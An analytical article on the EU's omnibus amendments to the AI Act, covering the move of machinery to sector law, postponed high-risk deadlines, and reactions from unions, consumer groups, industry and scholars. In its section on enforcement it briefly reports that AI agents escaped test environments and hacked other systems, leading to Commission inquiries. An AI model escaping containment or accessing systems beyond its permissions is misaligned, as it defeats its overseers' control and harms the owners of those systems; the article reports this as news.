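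The provider decides a component's intended purpose and has an obvious reason to describe it as convenience rather than safety. But the consequences of the component failing do not depend on that description, so the risk to physical safety looks manageable. The definition does not cover other kinds of harm. A feature that treats people unfairly without injuring anyone is not a safety component, and the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its use is listed in Annex III.

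The law also removes some products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as possible radio interference.

### Machinery and the forklift

The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues against the change with the example of a warehouse forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and the system fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but nobody can work out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

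The ETUC worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a brake. Under the adopted wording it would not, since preventing a collision is exactly what the brake is for. The change of section matters more. Assuming the forklift needs an outside assessment under machinery law, this is how the two arrangements compare:

| Safeguard | If machinery had stayed in Section A | Under the final law |
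|---|---|---|
| Good training data, tested accuracy, logs, human oversight | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Machinery rules that the Commission must write, applying by the same date |
| Quality management, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | The same |
| The warehouse gives oversight to a trained person, keeps the logs and tells staff about the system | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Not among the duties the Commission must carry over |
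| Forklifts of an older model, sold after 2 August 2028 | Exempt if the design has not changed significantly | Probably not exempt |

The first two rows show how the legislators responded to the unions. The law requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give "a level of protection consistent with" them. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the ones written for the AI Act. If the Commission does this properly, the forklift's maker will have to test whether the brake works when a person is half hidden by boxes, and make the system keep logs. The logs would matter most in the ETUC's story, because nobody was hurt, so the duty to report serious incidents would probably not apply.

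The ETUC's phrase "two-year limbo" fairly describes the forklift driver's position, but the postponement caused it, not the move of machinery to Section B. A forklift sold in the autumn of 2027 would not have had to meet the AI requirements under either section.

The third row shows a real loss, because the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect covers what manufacturers do but leaves out Article 26, which covers deployers. Ordinary workplace safety law still binds the warehouse, but it was not written with AI in mind.

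The last row shows a case where the new arrangement could be stricter. Unless the Commission copies the AI Act's grandfathering clause into the machinery rules, a forklift built in 2029 would have to meet those rules even if the model dates from 2027.

All of this depends on rules that do not exist yet. The ETUC wants a timetable, milestones and a say for unions, and points out that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. The rules will also face some political resistance. Axel Voss, who negotiated for the centre-right in the civil liberties committee, said in the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* that the EU should "generally" avoid additional AI requirements in laws for particular sectors. Parliament or the Council can veto the Commission's text. If either does, or if the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements do not automatically apply to machinery again,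 and the law provides no other fallback.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, makes a broader objection in *The AI Omnibus*, its summary of a paper it wrote with EDRi, Amnesty International and six other organisations. It argues that AI in machines can set the pace of work, hand out tasks and monitor people, while machinery law deals mainly with physical safety. The objection is partly right. Software that monitors workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour is on the Annex III list, and stays there even when it is built into a machine, but a conveyor belt that runs faster when AI predicts more orders probably isn't covered.

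### How the institutions judged it

Virkkunen said on the day of the deal that businesses and citizens wanted "to be able to innovate and feel safe", and that the agreement allowed both, Finance Connect reported. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote on X that the EU was "strengthening protections for our citizens", according to 150sec. Von der Leyen's description is true of the nudifier ban, which was not in the Commission's bill, but it fits the rest of the law poorly because the law's main effect is to postpone protections.

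Parliament's two co-rapporteurs described the law differently in its press release on the June vote. Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara said the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Kokalari's blunter description uses the word "pause", which the Commission's spokesman had rejected in July 2025, and it overstates the delay, because most of the Act was about to start on time. McNamara's description is more accurate about the Act's structure. He called the machinery change "limited" and stressed its safeguards, which the Commission had yet to write.

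### What consumer and digital-rights groups thought

BEUC's verdict on 7 May was harsh, but in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), the organisation also says that negotiators blocked the most harmful changes. It welcomed the decisions to keep toys and medical devices under the Act, retain registration and bring forward the deadline for marking AI-generated content.

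BEUC complained about the delay, the law's treatment of machinery, the wider relief for larger companies and "uncontrolled processing" of sensitive data. "Uncontrolled" is an exaggeration, because the law kept the original Act's conditions on using such data, though BEUC could reasonably doubt whether anyone will check compliance.

BEUC fears that the Commission's power to limit overlapping duties will open the way to further deregulation. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and which of the Act's requirements may therefore be limited. A medical device, for example, might need one risk management file instead of two. The law forbids any limitation that lowers the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can object within three months. As written, the power should reduce work without reducing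 protection, which is simplification in the strict sense. But the Commission is the first to judge whether protection is equivalent, and manufacturers will certainly try to influence that judgment.

AlgorithmWatch and its partners called the process "a vehicle for deregulation", though they too acknowledged that keeping registration had stopped "one of the worst Commission proposals". Unlike BEUC, they were uneasy even about the new bans. They did not dispute that the banned practices were harmful, but they objected that legislators had put the bans into a bill presented as technical simplification, even though the Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. They also thought a popular ban distracted from the rest of the deal.

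Like McNamara in January, they also worried about the precedent of reopening a law before it applies. The final text addresses this concern only in a recital, under which the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays".

### What industry thought

The technology associations were also disappointed. CCIA Europe called the deal a "missed opportunity", according to AI Law Wiki. DIGITALEUROPE applauded the change for machinery but called the deal a missed opportunity for medical technology, where it says 95% of companies are small firms or start-ups that still face overlapping rules. EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, supported the agreement on condition that it brought real simplification, EUbusiness reported.

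The law firm Linklaters judged in *Omnibus agreement* that the original proposals were modest and that the trilogues had watered them down further, but it still welcomed the delay and the machinery change. Reuters (2026) also used the phrase "watered down", but about the AI Act itself. Both uses are correct, because the final law weakened the Act, but Parliament and the member states had scaled back the changes first proposed.

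Stan (2026) headlined a July article *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. Almost any text between the original Act and what industry wanted would have disappointed both sides, so their criticism does not prove that the law strikes the right balance.

### Too cosmetic

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, instead calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that its problems lie in its design, so moving the dates fixes very little and "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain".

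She gives several examples. The harmonised standards are meant to work across sectors such as healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that suits one may be nearly useless for another. A single body can now check a product against both the AI Act and the safety law for that product, but few bodies are qualified to do both. Companies that test their AI in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision, cannot be fined if they follow the plan in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm and get no tax relief or similar reward. Countries also have an extra year, until August 2027, to open a sandbox.

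Much of this is persuasive. A standard that is too general to use will be no more useful in December 2027. She also points out, as both camps tend not to, that complicated rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, so a law can burden small companies and protect people badly at the same time.

Some of her examples are weaker. She objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but only a few developers train models close to that size. She also notes that the data protection authorities criticised the plan for an EU-level sandbox because it did not explicitly involve them. The final law largely resolves this, since the duty to involve data protection authorities now appears to cover the AI Office's sandbox too.

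"Cosmetic" also understates the effect of the delay. Sixteen months may change little for a provider waiting for a standard, but the delay determines whether anyone has to tell a job applicant in 2027 that software helped to reject her. Raposo looks at the law mostly from the side of those who must comply with it, and from that side a postponement does look like no change. She praises the nudifier ban, though, as proof that the EU can still identify a specific problem and fix it.

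### What started on time

Most of the Act's remaining provisions applied from 2 August 2026 as planned, including the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) stresses that these duties cover systems that were already on the market, so there is no lasting exemption like the one for high-risk systems. The grace period for marking AI-generated content ended on 2 December.

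The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also started on 2 August. It can demand access to the most advanced models, evaluate them and fine their providers. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus did not delay these powers, which are aimed most directly at the largest American developers. This is some evidence against the claim that the omnibus was a gift to those companies.

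The first real use of the powers seems close. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The ECR's failed amendment on research and testing, which few people noticed in June, would have strengthened that argument.

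The AI Office has new powers over AI systems, as distinct from models. Until December 2027 it can use them to enforce the bans, the transparency duties and AI literacy, but not the high-risk duties, which do not apply until then.

### What the 2027 review could reopen

When the Commission published the two omnibus bills, it also began a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and what they cost companies in total. The review covers the AI Act and is due in 2027. It cannot change a law, but the Commission can follow it with a new proposal.

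The review will most likely cover subjects that the trilogues only partly settled. Makers of medical devices and radio equipment will ask for what the machine builders got, and the Commission has already proposed moving medical devices in its separate health package. DIGITALEUROPE still wants to abolish the database for high-risk systems and the separate fundamental rights assessment. Rights groups could ask for more bans or for a compliance deadline for exempt hiring and credit systems, though the Commission's stated aim of cutting burdens works against them.

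The dates could also be reopened. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to repeat their 2025 argument in 2027 and cite the first delay as a precedent. But the AI omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with everyone hurrying. At that pace, a bill to postpone the Annex III duties again would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027 to take effect before 2 December.
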